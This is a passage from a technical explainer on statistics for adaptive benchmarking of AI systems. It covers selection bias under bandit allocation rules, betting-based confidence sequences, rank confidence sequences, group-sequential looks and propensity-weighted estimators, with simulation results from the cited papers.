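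In their 2020 paper on conditional bias, Shin and colleagues extend the analysis to systems that are not selected. Under lil' UCB, a system's average is biased upward in the runs where the method selects it and downward in the others. They prove the same for sequential halving, which has a fixed budget and drops the weaker half of the remaining systems after each round. Across all runs, each system's average under sequential halving is biased downward. The same argument applies to successive rejects.

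The 2020 paper also considers a head-to-head test that can stop in favor of either system. In runs that end with A declared better, A's average is too high and B's is too low. The reverse is true when B is declared better. The difference between them is exaggerated "toward the direction of decision" even if the decision is correct. Using the same procedure for both systems therefore doesn't make the gap between their reported scores a fair estimate.

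### How large the bias is

Both groups ran simulations with normally distributed scores that have a standard deviation of 1. Shin and colleagues used three systems with true scores of 1, 2 and 3, tested each once, and let a sampling rule allocate the rest of a fixed budget of 200 tests. They found these biases:

| Sampling rule | True score 1 | True score 2 | True score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | −0.291 | −0.363 | −0.006 |
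| Thompson sampling | −0.081 | −0.262 | −0.106 |
| Greedy | −0.095 | −0.292 | −0.149 |

All nine biases are negative, as the theorem requires. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, the best system's average score has almost no bias because that system gets most of the tests, but the second-best system's average is well below its true score. The measured lead between them therefore averages about 1.36 instead of 1. Greedy testing biases the best system's average more because it can stop testing that system after one bad score.

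To show that the bias can also be positive, they used three systems with true scores of g, 0 and −g. They tested the systems in turn, equally often, stopped once the leader was ahead by 0.7g, and reported the highest average. That average was too high by 0.253 when g was 1, by 0.106 when g was 3 and by 0.068 when g was 5. The bias was largest when the systems were closest, since luck then had more influence on which one led. With lil' UCB, by contrast, wider gaps gave a larger bias, because the method needed fewer tests to reach a decision.

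Nie and colleagues placed the true scores closer together. With two systems at 1 and 0.75, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29 after eight tests, depending on the rule, and between −0.25 and −0.32 after 16. With five systems between 0.25 and 1, it was between −0.27 and −0.37 after 40 tests. More testing usually reduces the bias. Under a version of greedy testing that picks a random system 10% of the time, the bias almost disappeared in long runs. Under pure greedy testing, it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 tests, because a system that starts badly may never be tested again.

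These figures overstate the bias an evaluator would see in benchmark points, because a pass-or-fail score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 and most evaluations give each system more than a handful of items. The averages most at risk of bias are those of systems that an evaluator drops after only a few items.

Nie and colleagues also counted how many of the five systems' averages were too low in each run after 100 tests. At least three were too low in 59–74% of runs, depending on the rule, compared with 50% if the errors had been independent and symmetric. All five were too low in only 5–8% of runs, so in more than nine runs out of ten, at least one system looked better than it was. An evaluator who reports the highest average is likely to pick such a system.

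They tried two main ways of removing the bias. In data splitting, the evaluator runs two tests each time the rule picks a system, uses one result to guide later choices and keeps the other for the final average. This removes the bias but discards half the data, and in the short runs the mean squared error was 1–35% higher than that of the uncorrected average. Their second method, a conditional maximum likelihood estimate, finds the true scores that would best explain the results given the rule's choices. It left 2–18% of the original bias and reduced the mean squared error by 1–60%.

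The second method requires the evaluator to know the exact sampling rule and add random noise to its choices during testing, so it can't correct an ordinary evaluation afterward. Shin and colleagues point out that such corrections typically address only adaptive sampling and offer no guarantee when the evaluator also stops early or selects a promising system.

### Small bias and poor coverage

An average can be unbiased even if its confidence interval misses the true score too often. In an example from Shin and colleagues, an evaluator tests system A once. If the result is unusually far from A's true score in either direction, the evaluator gives all the remaining tests to system B. Otherwise, A gets them all. The rule is artificial because a real evaluator wouldn't know the true score, but it treats high and low results the same way, so A's average is unbiased.

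Suppose "unusually far" means more than 1.96 standard deviations, which happens 5% of the time. In those runs, A's interval uses a single extreme score and always misses. In the other runs, it misses about 5% of the time when the budget is large. Coverage is therefore about 90%, and increasing the budget further does not restore it to 95%, even though A's expected number of tests grows without limit. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017) likewise warn in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* that adaptive collection can distort an estimate's distribution in ways that persist even with infinite data.

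With a realistic rule, the interval also usually misses more often on one side than the other. Suppose a company's current system is known to score 50%, and a challenger's true score is also 50%. The company tests the challenger on random items, checks the results after 100 and 1,000 items, and drops it if the ordinary 95% interval lies entirely below 50%. Otherwise it continues to 10,000 items. The challenger's average is biased downward by only about 0.4 points, because the company seldom drops it early. But whenever the company does, the interval has missed the true score, so coverage falls to about 90%, and the interval is too low in roughly three-quarters of the misses.

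Adding 0.4 points to every average would remove the bias but lower the intervals' coverage to below 85%. Most runs reach 10,000 items, where the average needs almost no correction and the standard error is only 0.5 points, so the shift would move their intervals by most of a standard error. In most of the runs that ended early, the shift would be far too small to help.

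## Intervals that stay valid at every look

In the challenger example, three looks at the ordinary interval lowered its coverage from 95% to about 90%, and more looks would lower it further. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if an analyst applies a 5% test to normally distributed data at five equally spaced looks, and there is no real difference, at least one look shows a significant result about 14% of the time. With ten looks, it is about 19%. An evaluator who recomputed the ordinary interval after every test and never stopped would be certain to see it exclude the true score at some point.

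A confidence sequence has to be wider than the ordinary interval to avoid this. Building one from a betting game is the simplest way to see how much wider, and why the guarantee still holds under adaptive testing.

### Betting against a proposed score

Suppose someone proposes that a system's true score is q. A gambler who doubts this starts with one unit of money and bets on every test before seeing the result. If the score is X, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

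1 + λ(X − q),

where λ is the stake. A positive λ is a bet that the true score is above q, and a negative one is a bet that it is below. The rules limit λ so that wealth can never become negative. With q = 0.5 and λ = 1, a pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and a failure halves it.

If q is the true score, X − q is zero on average, so the factor is one on average whatever the stake. The gambler can change λ before every test, using all the earlier results, and still can't expect to make money. If q is wrong, a sensible gambler will get rich. Eight passes in a row turn one unit into 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, which would be surprising if the system's true score were 50%.

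Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives a limit on how often such a surprise can happen. In a fair game that starts with one unit, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove it, suppose the gambler quits as soon as their wealth reaches 1/α, or after n tests if it hasn't. No quitting rule makes a fair game profitable, so the final wealth is still one on average. It is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in the runs that got there, so

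1 = E[final wealth] ≥ (1/α) · P(wealth reaches 1/α within n tests).

The probability is therefore at most α for every n, so the bound also holds without a limit on the number of tests.

To get an interval, the gambler plays against every possible q between 0 and 1 at once, with separate money for each game. The evaluator permanently discards a value of q when the wealth in its game reaches 1/α, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The values that remain after t tests form the interval Cₜ. The game for the true score μ is fair, so the probability that the evaluator ever discards μ is at most 5%. The intervals therefore form a confidence sequence. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed this method and showed that it gives much narrower intervals than earlier methods when scores vary little.

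The gambler doesn't know whether q is too high or too low, so they can put half the money on each possibility. For the system that got 20 out of 20 questions right, the ordinary interval ran from 100% to 100%. With a stake of 1, each pass multiplies the half bet on a higher score by 2 − q, so after 20 passes that half is worth 0.5 · (2 − q)²⁰. This is at least 20 for every q up to about 0.80, so the interval runs from 80% to 100%. For a system dropped after three failures, the same stakes exclude no value of q, so the interval is still 0% to 100%.

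The stake λ affects the interval's width but not its validity. Suppose q is 0.5 and the true score is 0.6. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth changes by an average of 0.6 · ln 1.5 + 0.4 · ln 0.5 ≈ −0.03 per test, so the wealth shrinks toward zero even though the proposal is wrong. The best stake, λ = 0.4, raises the logarithm by an average of 0.02 per test, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 tests.

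Nobody knows the best stake beforehand because it depends on the true score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend estimating it from earlier results. The stake for test t is

λₜ = √( 2 ln(2/α) / (σ̂² · t · ln(t + 1)) ),

where σ̂² is the variance estimated from the scores before test t, with a cap that prevents the gambler from losing everything at once. The stakes shrink over time, which lets the evaluator exclude values of q closer and closer to the true score. Another solution is to divide the money among several gamblers with different fixed stakes and add up what they have.

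The gambler's wealth is an e-process. An e-process for a hypothesis is a nonnegative quantity that is updated as results arrive and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most one at any stopping time. Ville's inequality holds for every e-process. The average of several e-processes computed from the same results is also an e-process, however strongly they depend on each other.

### Why any allocation rule is safe

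When there are several systems, the evaluator sets up separate games for each. Before each test, the allocation rule uses the history to choose a system. The wealth in that system's games then changes by the usual factor, and the wealth in the other games stays the same.

Consider the game against system i's true score, μᵢ, and let W be the gambler's wealth in it just before the next test. If the rule chooses another system, the wealth after the test is still W. If it chooses system i, the expected wealth is

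W · (1 + λ(E[X | history] − μᵢ)) = W,

because the next score has an expected value of μᵢ whatever happened before. The expected wealth is W in both cases, so the game remains fair. It makes no difference whether the rule is UCB-E, Thompson sampling or a person following a hunch. A gambler who may sit out some rounds, and who decides which ones by looking at past results, still can't expect to profit from a fair game.

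A system's average score lacks this protection because the evaluator divides by the number of tests, which depended on the scores. The betting game uses each deviation from q when it is observed, without dividing by the number of tests.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the game is fair, meaning that wealth stays constant in expectation for every permitted stake, if and only if the expected next score, given the history, is always μ. Everything else about the scores may change from test to test. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the distribution of each score after seeing the history and the gambler's stakes, as long as its mean is μ.

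The evaluator can cover all m systems at once by dividing α equally among them. Each game then ends when the gambler's wealth reaches m/α, which is 200 for ten systems at 95% confidence. The probability that any of the m intervals ever misses its true value is at most α, even if all the systems answer the same items.

These intervals stay valid under any allocation rule, so the selected system's interval is valid even when sampling, stopping and selection all depend on interim results. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that the guarantee also holds at times picked in hindsight. If an analyst goes back and reports the interval from the point where a system's average peaked, that interval still has at least the stated coverage, although the average itself is biased.

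### What the evaluator has to guarantee

The proof holds only for scores with a known minimum and maximum. Pass-or-fail results and grades between 0 and 1 qualify, but running times and dollar costs don't unless the evaluator sets a maximum.

Items must be fresh random draws from a population or come from a fixed benchmark that has been shuffled. If an unshuffled benchmark file starts with its easiest questions, the expected score on the early ones is above μ, and the gambler will make money by betting against the true value of μ.

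On a fixed benchmark, the gambler also has to account for the items already used. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the proposal is 50%, or 250 right answers. If the system gets 70 of the first 100 right, the proposal would require 180 right answers among the remaining 400, so the gambler must now bet against 45%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend their method to this kind of sampling. The interval becomes especially narrow toward the end of the benchmark, because few items are left to change the score.

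The system must also stay the same throughout the evaluation. If a company updates the model behind its interface halfway through, there is no longer a single true score. Howard and colleagues have a version of the interval that covers the average of the expected scores over all the tests so far, even if they differ. After an update, that average mixes the old and new models, so it may not be useful.

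Finally, the evaluator can't discard an item after seeing its score. Suppose a system's true score is 50%, and the evaluator throws out a fifth of its failures because the logs suggest a technical fault, without checking the passes for similar faults. The recorded scores then have a mean of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 55.6%, and the confidence sequence will narrow around that figure and eventually exclude 50%. Rules for excluding items are harmless if the evaluator applies them before the test or without regard to the result. The list of systems also has to be complete before testing starts, because the evaluator has divided α among them.

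### The price in width

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 makes the cost easy to calculate. For one system and one planned sample size of k items, the interval extends

√( ln(2/α) / (2k) )

on either side of the average. It requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, and it is valid in small samples. With 500 items and 95% confidence, the half-width is 0.061, or 6.1 points, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary interval at a score of 50%. For ten systems, α/10 replaces α and the half-width grows to 7.7 points.

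The crudest way to allow for every look is to divide α further among all possible sample sizes. The evaluator can give sample size k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), because these shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to one. With m systems, the error rate for one system after k tests is then α/(m · k(k + 1)). For ten systems and 500 items, the half-width is 13.6 points. That is almost twice the 7.7 points for a single planned look, and matching that width would take more than three times as many items.

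Howard and colleagues get a much better result with a mixture bound. A single fixed stake works best at one particular sample size, so they average the wealth over a whole range of stakes drawn from a normal distribution. With V = k/4, the largest possible variance of a sum of k scores, the half-width is

(1/k) · √( (V + ρ) · ln((V + ρ)/(α²ρ)) ).

The evaluator uses ρ to choose the sample size at which the interval should be tightest. The table gives half-widths in percentage points, with the mixture tuned for 500 items.

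| Interval | 100 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one system, one planned look, score of 50% | 9.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Hoeffding, one system, one planned look | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Hoeffding, ten systems, one planned look | 17.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Hoeffding, ten systems, every look, simple split | 27.6 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Mixture, one system, every look | 16.7 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Mixture, ten systems, every look | 20.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

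At 500 items, looking after every test with the mixture bound widens the interval by less than one point, and keeping the same width would take about 19% more items. Most of the 13.6 points came from the wasteful split. Tuning matters only moderately. Howard and colleagues calculate that the bound is about 20% wider, relative to the standard error, at a hundred times the sample size it was tuned for. They also found that one of their bounds stays within twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

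The Hoeffding and mixture figures in the table assume the worst case, a true score of 50%. The scores of a system that passes 95% of items vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.5. Betting methods adapt to the variance in the data. For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the half-width of one of their simpler intervals approaches σ√(2 ln(2/α)/k), where σ is the true standard deviation. For the 95% system and 500 items, this formula gives 2.6 points instead of Hoeffding's 6.1. In simulations, their full betting intervals were narrower still when scores were skewed and had low variance, but about as wide as the alternatives when scores were 0 or 1 with equal probability.

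For adaptive evaluation, this is useful mainly when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. A moderate number of tests can give a tight interval for a strong system on an easy benchmark or for an attack that rarely succeeds. It can't do so for two systems that both score around 50%, mostly because of ordinary sampling error, which no method removes.

### Ranks that stay valid

Readers of a leaderboard usually care more about the order of the systems than about each score. If two systems' score intervals don't overlap, their order is clear, but requiring separate intervals wastes information when both systems answered the same items. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) constructs a set of possible ranks for each system. With 95% probability, every set contains its system's true rank at every look.

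Khosravi and Huo simulated six models with equal true scores answering 2,000 items, and recomputed standard 95% rank intervals at 200 looks. At least one interval was wrong in 30% of runs when the intervals were based on an exact test, and in 51% when they used a normal approximation. With Khosravi and Huo's own method, this happened in 1.6% of runs. At a single planned look, the standard intervals were wrong in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, respectively, so repeated looking caused the failures.

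Six exactly tied models are an unfavorable case for the standard method. Its error rates were 9.7% and 18% with two tied pairs among the six models, and 4.6% and 11.7% with no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 points. The new method's rates were 0.3% and 0.2%.

The method starts with a gambler for every ordered pair of models. The gambler for "A is better than B" wins when A passes an item that B fails, loses when B passes an item that A fails, and keeps its wealth when the results agree. Each gambler splits its money equally among five stakes, from 3% to 50% of current wealth. Suppose A and B disagree on 40 items and A is right on 30. If the items are random draws from a population, the gambler for "A is better than B" then has a wealth of about 49. If A and B were the only pair under comparison, the threshold at the 95% level would be 20, so this would be enough to conclude that A is better.

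With many pairs, some gambler may get rich by luck. The usual Bonferroni correction divides α equally among the pairs, so with three models and six ordered pairs, a gambler's wealth has to reach 120. Khosravi and Huo instead test complete orderings. Three models have 13 possible orderings, including ties. If the true order is A, then B, then C, the three gamblers who bet on B over A, C over B and C over A should all fail to get rich. The method averages their wealths and permanently eliminates the ordering if the average reaches 20. If all three models are tied, all six gamblers should fail to get rich, so the average includes all six.

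The average for the true ordering is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the true ordering has at least a 95% chance of never being eliminated. The leaderboard reports that A is better than B once every surviving ordering puts A strictly above B, and A's rank set contains every rank that A holds in some surviving ordering. Each average includes at most six wealths, so a single wealth of 120 eliminates every ordering that contradicts it. The method can therefore settle every comparison that Bonferroni settles, and sometimes more.

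The number of orderings grows quickly, to 545,835 for eight models. For larger sets, Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a faster shortcut that may settle fewer comparisons. The gain over Bonferroni was small anyway, at about 7% more comparisons settled after 500 items and at most 3% more after 4,000. The choice of stakes mattered far more. With six models about two points apart, a fixed stake of 25% settled only 7 of the 15 comparisons after 20,000 items, while the spread of five stakes settled 14. The fixed stake was too large for such small gaps, so most of those gamblers went broke even though they had bet on the better model.

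### Retiring systems early

Khosravi and Huo allow the evaluator to stop testing a model at any time, using any rule based on the scores so far. The wealth in every pair that includes that model then freezes at its current value and still counts in the averages, by the same argument as for untested systems. The evaluator has to use the current wealth because, as Yury Tavyrikov and colleagues showed in 2026, averaging the highest values the wealths have reached can break the guarantee.

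Retiring models saves the most tests when the question is narrow, such as whether each model is in the top three. In a simulation of that question with 20 models and 5,000 items, retiring each model as soon as its own status was clear took 22% of the tests in a full evaluation. Testing every model until all of their statuses were clear took 84%.

Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, they determined whether each model ranked in the top three using 6.2% of a full evaluation, or roughly 344,000 tests instead of 5.5 million. None of the reported results was wrong in 50 random orderings of the questions.

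The percentage is so low because most of the 395 models are far from the top three, so the method can drop them almost at once. When the replay included only the 20 highest-scoring models, it used 31% of a full evaluation. On the other five benchmarks, the replay with all the models used between 15% and 47%, and on four of them the method never determined whether a few models near the boundary were in the top three. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with only 1,267 items, was the hardest benchmark to rank models on. Halfway through it, the method had settled 26% of the true differences among all the models, compared with 86% on MMLU.

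Retirement is a limited kind of adaptive allocation, closer to successive rejects than to UCB-E because a retired model can't return. On a fixed benchmark, Khosravi and Huo let a paused pair resume only if the evaluator first runs the items it skipped, so the pause no longer reduces the number of evaluations. Confidence sequences for separate scores don't have this restriction, because each system can resume where it stopped in its own shuffled list of items.

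The method also gives ranks without scores. An evaluator who wants both can reserve half of α for the ranks and divide the other half among the systems' score intervals. But a system that retired early will have a wide score interval, even if its rank is clear.

### Limits and loss of power

The guarantee doesn't hold if earlier scores influence which item comes next, because that item is then no longer a random draw. Khosravi and Huo suggest that the reweighting in CELEUS, a method that selects items for a single system, could restore the guarantee, but they don't work this out. The set of models must also be fixed at the start. A new model changes the possible orderings and the average for each of them, so a leaderboard that accepts models every month would have to reserve part of α for later models. This is a serious restriction for public leaderboards, which are updated mainly to add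 new models.

An evaluator who will look only once, and early, can do better with a fixed-sample method. Among the 20 top models, standard methods settled up to eight percentage points more of the true differences after a quarter of a benchmark's items. Halfway through, the new method did at least as well as the strongest standard method on five of six benchmarks and was four points behind on the sixth. Its lead toward the end comes mostly from accounting for how few items are left, rather than from better statistics. The standard methods treat the items as a sample from an endless supply.

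The error rate of 1.6% is below the permitted 5%, which suggests that power could be higher. But Ville's bound itself is not very loose. In a simulation with four tied models, a fixed stake and a permitted error rate of 20%, the method eliminated the true ordering in 18.4% of runs.

### Leaderboards built from complete runs

Language models often give different answers when run again on the same question. Khosravi and Huo mainly treat one set of recorded scores as fixed and rank the models by it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, instead rank models by their expected score over repeated runs of the same benchmark. They ran ten models 20 times on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs. The differences were always among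 three closely matched models.

BB-EDGE also uses betting wealth for each pair of models, but the evaluator checks the results only after every model has completed the whole benchmark. On GSM8K, BB-EDGE settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, or 26,380 queries. The fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six runs to match it. BB-EDGE is efficient for confirming a ranking, but the evaluator can't save money by stopping partway through a run.

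Gao and colleagues don't treat the items as a stream because one model may be better on some questions and worse on others while the two averages are equal, and because the turns of one conversation may depend on each other. In their simulations, an item-by-item version of SERPANT, a method designed for pairwise votes, falsely declared one model better under each of these conditions. A random item order deals with the first problem when each item is used once, since the expected difference on the next item is then the average over the remaining items. It doesn't make the turns of a conversation independent, but an evaluator can avoid that problem by treating the whole conversation as a single item.

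BB-EDGE assumes that complete runs are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't ensure this if the runs share a cache or a source of randomness in the grading.

Their simulations also tested asymptotic confidence sequences, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes as the time-uniform counterpart of intervals based on the central limit theorem. These rely on a large-sample approximation instead of a bound that holds at every sample size. The version tested exceeded the permitted error rate. They seem particularly risky in adaptive testing, because it leaves many systems with only a few tests.

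### A few scheduled looks

Clinical trials have long used a simpler solution called group-sequential testing. Researchers decide in advance how many times they will look and use a stricter threshold than usual at each look. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, it is about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the margin for one system after 500 items is 5.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary interval and 6.8 for the mixture bound.

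*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 vision-language models. Stopping when a model's margin reached 2.5 points cut the number of tests by 80%. The method could also separate 76% of 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. Part of this improvement comes from extra testing, because the sequential method could use all 14,400 items when a pair was close.

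The method assumes independent scores, an approximately normal average and a number of looks fixed in advance. The evaluator may stop at any scheduled look for any reason, but can't add a look because the result is nearly significant. Arviv and colleagues also made no correction for comparing many pairs. Khosravi and Huo tried a Pocock design with ten looks on their 20 simulated models, and it used about as much of the evaluation budget as their own method. It determined every model's top-three status in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for theirs. When they added a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs, the figure fell to 3%.

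Scheduled looks fit poorly with rules such as UCB-E, under which a system can end with an unscheduled number of tests, such as 137. They fit better with successive rejects. In the earlier example with four systems and 400 tests, each system always ends with 63, 84 or 126 tests. If the evaluator divides α equally among the 12 combinations of system and sample size, Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 15.7 points for a finalist, which has 126 tests. The mixture bound, tuned for 126 tests, gives 15.6 and allows a look after every test. Fixing the schedule therefore has little benefit here unless the evaluator is willing to rely on the normal approximation.

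## Reweighting scores by the chance of being tested

Confidence sequences are valid under any allocation rule, but they are wider than ordinary intervals. An evaluator who chooses the system for each test at random, with known probabilities, can use those probabilities, called propensities, to correct for the allocation directly. The resulting intervals are often narrower.

### Dividing by the propensity

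Let e be the probability, given the history, that system A gets the next test, and let X be A's score if it does. Inverse propensity weighting replaces the score with

Γ = X/e if A gets the test, and Γ = 0 if another system gets it.

The estimate of A's true score μ is the average of Γ over all T tests, including those that went to other systems. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines:

E[Γₜ | history] = eₜ · (μ/eₜ) + (1 − eₜ) · 0 = μ,

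E[(Γ₁ + … + Γ_T)/T] = μ.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that the second line works because T is fixed in advance, unlike the divisor of a plain average.

In the earlier three-test example, systems A and B each pass half of all items, and whichever leads after they have taken one item each gets the third test. Suppose the leader now gets that test with probability 0.9. Both systems are certain to be tested in the first round, so their first-round scores keep a weight of one. A's weighted estimate is the average of its first score and its value of Γ for the third item.

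| First results | A's propensity for the third item | A's expected plain average | A's expected weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| A passes, B fails | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B passes | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Both fail | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| **Mean of the four** | | **0.45** | **0.5** |

The plain average is 5 points too low. Weighting removes this bias, but individual estimates can be absurd. In the third row, A's weighted estimate is 0% in 95% of cases and 500% in the rest.

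For a pass-or-fail score, the variance of Γ is μ/e − μ². At a true score of 50%, this is 0.25 when e is 1, 0.75 when e is 0.5, and 4.75 when e is 0.1. Part of the increase is unavoidable, since a system with a propensity of 0.1 gets only about 100 of 1,000 tests. The ordinary margin for 100 tests is 9.8 points, but the weighted estimate has a margin of 13.5 points, so weighting itself adds 3.7 points.

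### Subtracting a prediction

The extra variance arises because the weighted estimate depends on how many tests A happens to get. If A gets 110 tests instead of the expected 100 and passes half of them, the estimate is 55 × 10/1,000 = 55%. The augmented estimator avoids this by weighting only the difference between the score and a prediction m:

Γ = m + (X − m)/e if A gets the test, and Γ = m otherwise.

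Its expected value is m + e · (μ − m)/e = μ, so it remains unbiased even if the prediction is poor. This only requires that m come from the history and not from the score it predicts. Hadad and colleagues set m to A's average score so far.

With a prediction of 0.5, the estimate in the example is 50% whether A gets 100 tests or 110. The variance of Γ falls from 4.75 to 2.5, which brings the margin back to 9.8 points. If the prediction is wrong by ten points, the margin rises only to 10.0 points.

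### Weights that stabilize the variance

An unbiased estimate can still have an unreliable interval. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with two identical systems. In the first half of the evaluation, each test is equally likely to go to either system. In the second half, the system that was ahead at halfway gets each test with probability 0.9.

A's propensity in the second half is therefore 0.9 or 0.1, depending on luck, and its estimate is much more precise in the first case. Over many repetitions, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which is not normal. A larger budget doesn't help, because two tied systems are equally likely to be ahead at halfway however many tests are run. Hadad and colleagues simulated the example with a million tests, and the inverse-weighted estimate was still heavy-tailed. Dividing each estimate by its own standard error left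 only a small departure from normality in this mild example.

Their solution is to give each Γ a second weight, h, and report

(h₁Γ₁ + … + h_TΓ_T) / (h₁ + … + h_T).

If the predictions are good, the variance of the numerator is roughly σ² times the sum of h²/e, where σ² is the variance of a single score. Setting h = √(e/T) makes every term of that sum equal to 1/T, so the sum is one whatever the chances of being tested. The denominator varies, but it cancels when the evaluator divides the error by its standard error. The resulting ratio is approximately normal in large samples. The weights introduce a small bias because their sum is random, but this bias vanishes as the evaluation grows.

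In effect, each observed score now has a weight of 1/√e instead of 1/e. A test with a propensity of 0.1 counts three times as much as one with a propensity of 0.9, not nine times. For 1,000 tests of two systems that both score 50%, the standard errors in percentage points are approximately:

| A's position at halfway | Expected tests of A | Plain average | Inverse weighting | Augmented | Augmented, with stabilizing weights |
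|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 700 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Behind | 300 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The last two columns assume accurate predictions. The plain average has the smallest standard errors, but its interval isn't valid here.

Hadad and colleagues also propose a "two-point" scheme that reduces the variance further. It fixes a total variance allowance and sets how much of the remainder to use at each test. If a system seems likely to be the best, the scheme spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining tests. If the system looks weak, the scheme uses more of it now, because later tests will be rare and have very large inverse weights. Under Thompson sampling, the propensity is the estimated probability that the system is the best, so the scheme uses it as the weight when averaging the two plans.

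They tested these methods on three systems under Thompson sampling, with up to 100,000 tests and 100,000 repetitions. The systems' true values were equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart, with noise between −1 and 1. When the gaps were small or zero, ordinary intervals around the plain average contained the true value far less often than they should have. The unweighted augmented estimator was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. With stabilizing weights, coverage was roughly correct, and the two-point scheme gave narrower intervals than the simpler weights. These results held even when the gaps were large and the worst system got only about 50 of the 100,000 tests.

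Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences also covered the true values in these simulations, but they were conservative and often wider. Plain averages often had a smaller mean squared error than the weighted estimates, especially when the gaps were large. An evaluator may therefore get a better point estimate from the plain average and a better interval from the weighted one.

### Randomization and the exploration floor

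The evaluator has to know each propensity exactly, which means recording it when choosing the system. Thompson sampling doesn't produce these probabilities automatically. A practical solution is to estimate them by simulation, raise any that are too small, and then draw the system from the adjusted probabilities. The recorded propensities are then exact, even if the simulation was rough.

Propensities also mustn't shrink too quickly. Hadad and colleagues require the propensity at test t to stay above some multiple of t^(−a), where a < 1, and used t^(−0.7)/3 in their simulations. The most efficient bandit algorithms test weak systems less often than this condition requires. A fixed exploration floor is simpler but can use up much of the budget. A floor of 5% for each of ten systems commits half the budget to uniform testing, and with a hundred systems the floor can't be higher than 1%.

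The evaluator must also fix the total number of tests in advance. If the evaluator stops when A's estimate looks good, the second line of the proof fails, and the normal approximation has no counterpart to Ville's inequality to bound the resulting error. Hadad and colleagues leave random stopping as an open problem.

The method fails when the allocation rule is deterministic. Under UCB-E, the system with the highest index has a propensity of one and all others have a propensity of zero. When A's propensity is zero, Γ is always zero, whatever A's true score, so the first line of the proof fails. Successive rejects has the same problem, because a system's propensity is zero once the evaluator has dropped it. Deshpande and colleagues note that propensity methods are ineffective for UCB algorithms.

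Randomizing some of UCB's choices is safer than estimating propensities from how often it has chosen each system so far. Hadad and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal of the latter kind but warn that it doesn't guarantee a normally distributed estimate. With ten systems, an evaluator could follow UCB-E 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the ten uniformly at random. The system with the highest index would then have a propensity of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The inverse weights would be as large as 100, so the weaker systems' scores would remain imprecise.

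### When the plain average is enough

Other researchers argue that some adaptive rules need no correction. In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave a condition, now called stability, under which ordinary large-sample intervals remain correct. For the number of tests N that a system gets, it requires a nonrandom number n* such that

N/n* → 1 and n* → ∞ as the total budget grows.

In other words, someone who knew all the true scores could predict nearly exactly how many tests each system would get. To see why this is enough, let M be the system's average and D the sum of its deviations from μ. Then

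√N · (M − μ) = √(n*/N) · D/√n*.

The first factor tends to one. D is like the winnings in a fair game, and its accumulated variance divided by n* is σ²N/n*, which converges to σ². The second factor is therefore approximately normal, by a version of the central limit theorem for fair games.

Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, prove that a standard UCB rule is stable, even when several systems tie for best. Its index is the average so far plus √(2 ln T/k), where k is the system's number of tests. If a system's true score is Δ below the best, the rule gives it about

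(1/√n* + Δ/√(2 ln T))⁻²

tests, where n* is the number that the best system gets and the counts add up to T. With 1,000 tests and two systems ten points apart, the formula predicts about 750 and 250. If the systems tie, it predicts an equal split. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) also concludes that evaluators can use the ordinary interval with this rule as if the data weren't adaptive.

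The guarantee holds only in the limit, and convergence is slow. Suppose two pass-or-fail systems, A and B, both score 50%, but luck puts A's average ahead by one standard error of the difference. Setting the two indexes equal shows that A gets about 19% more than an equal share of 1,000 tests, and still about 13% more with a million tests. Deshpande and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests of two identical systems under a different UCB rule, and the split varied widely between runs. Khamaru and Zhang's result for a growing number of systems, m, also requires ln m/ln T to approach zero, where T is the number of tests. With 100 systems and 10,000 tests, the ratio is 0.5.

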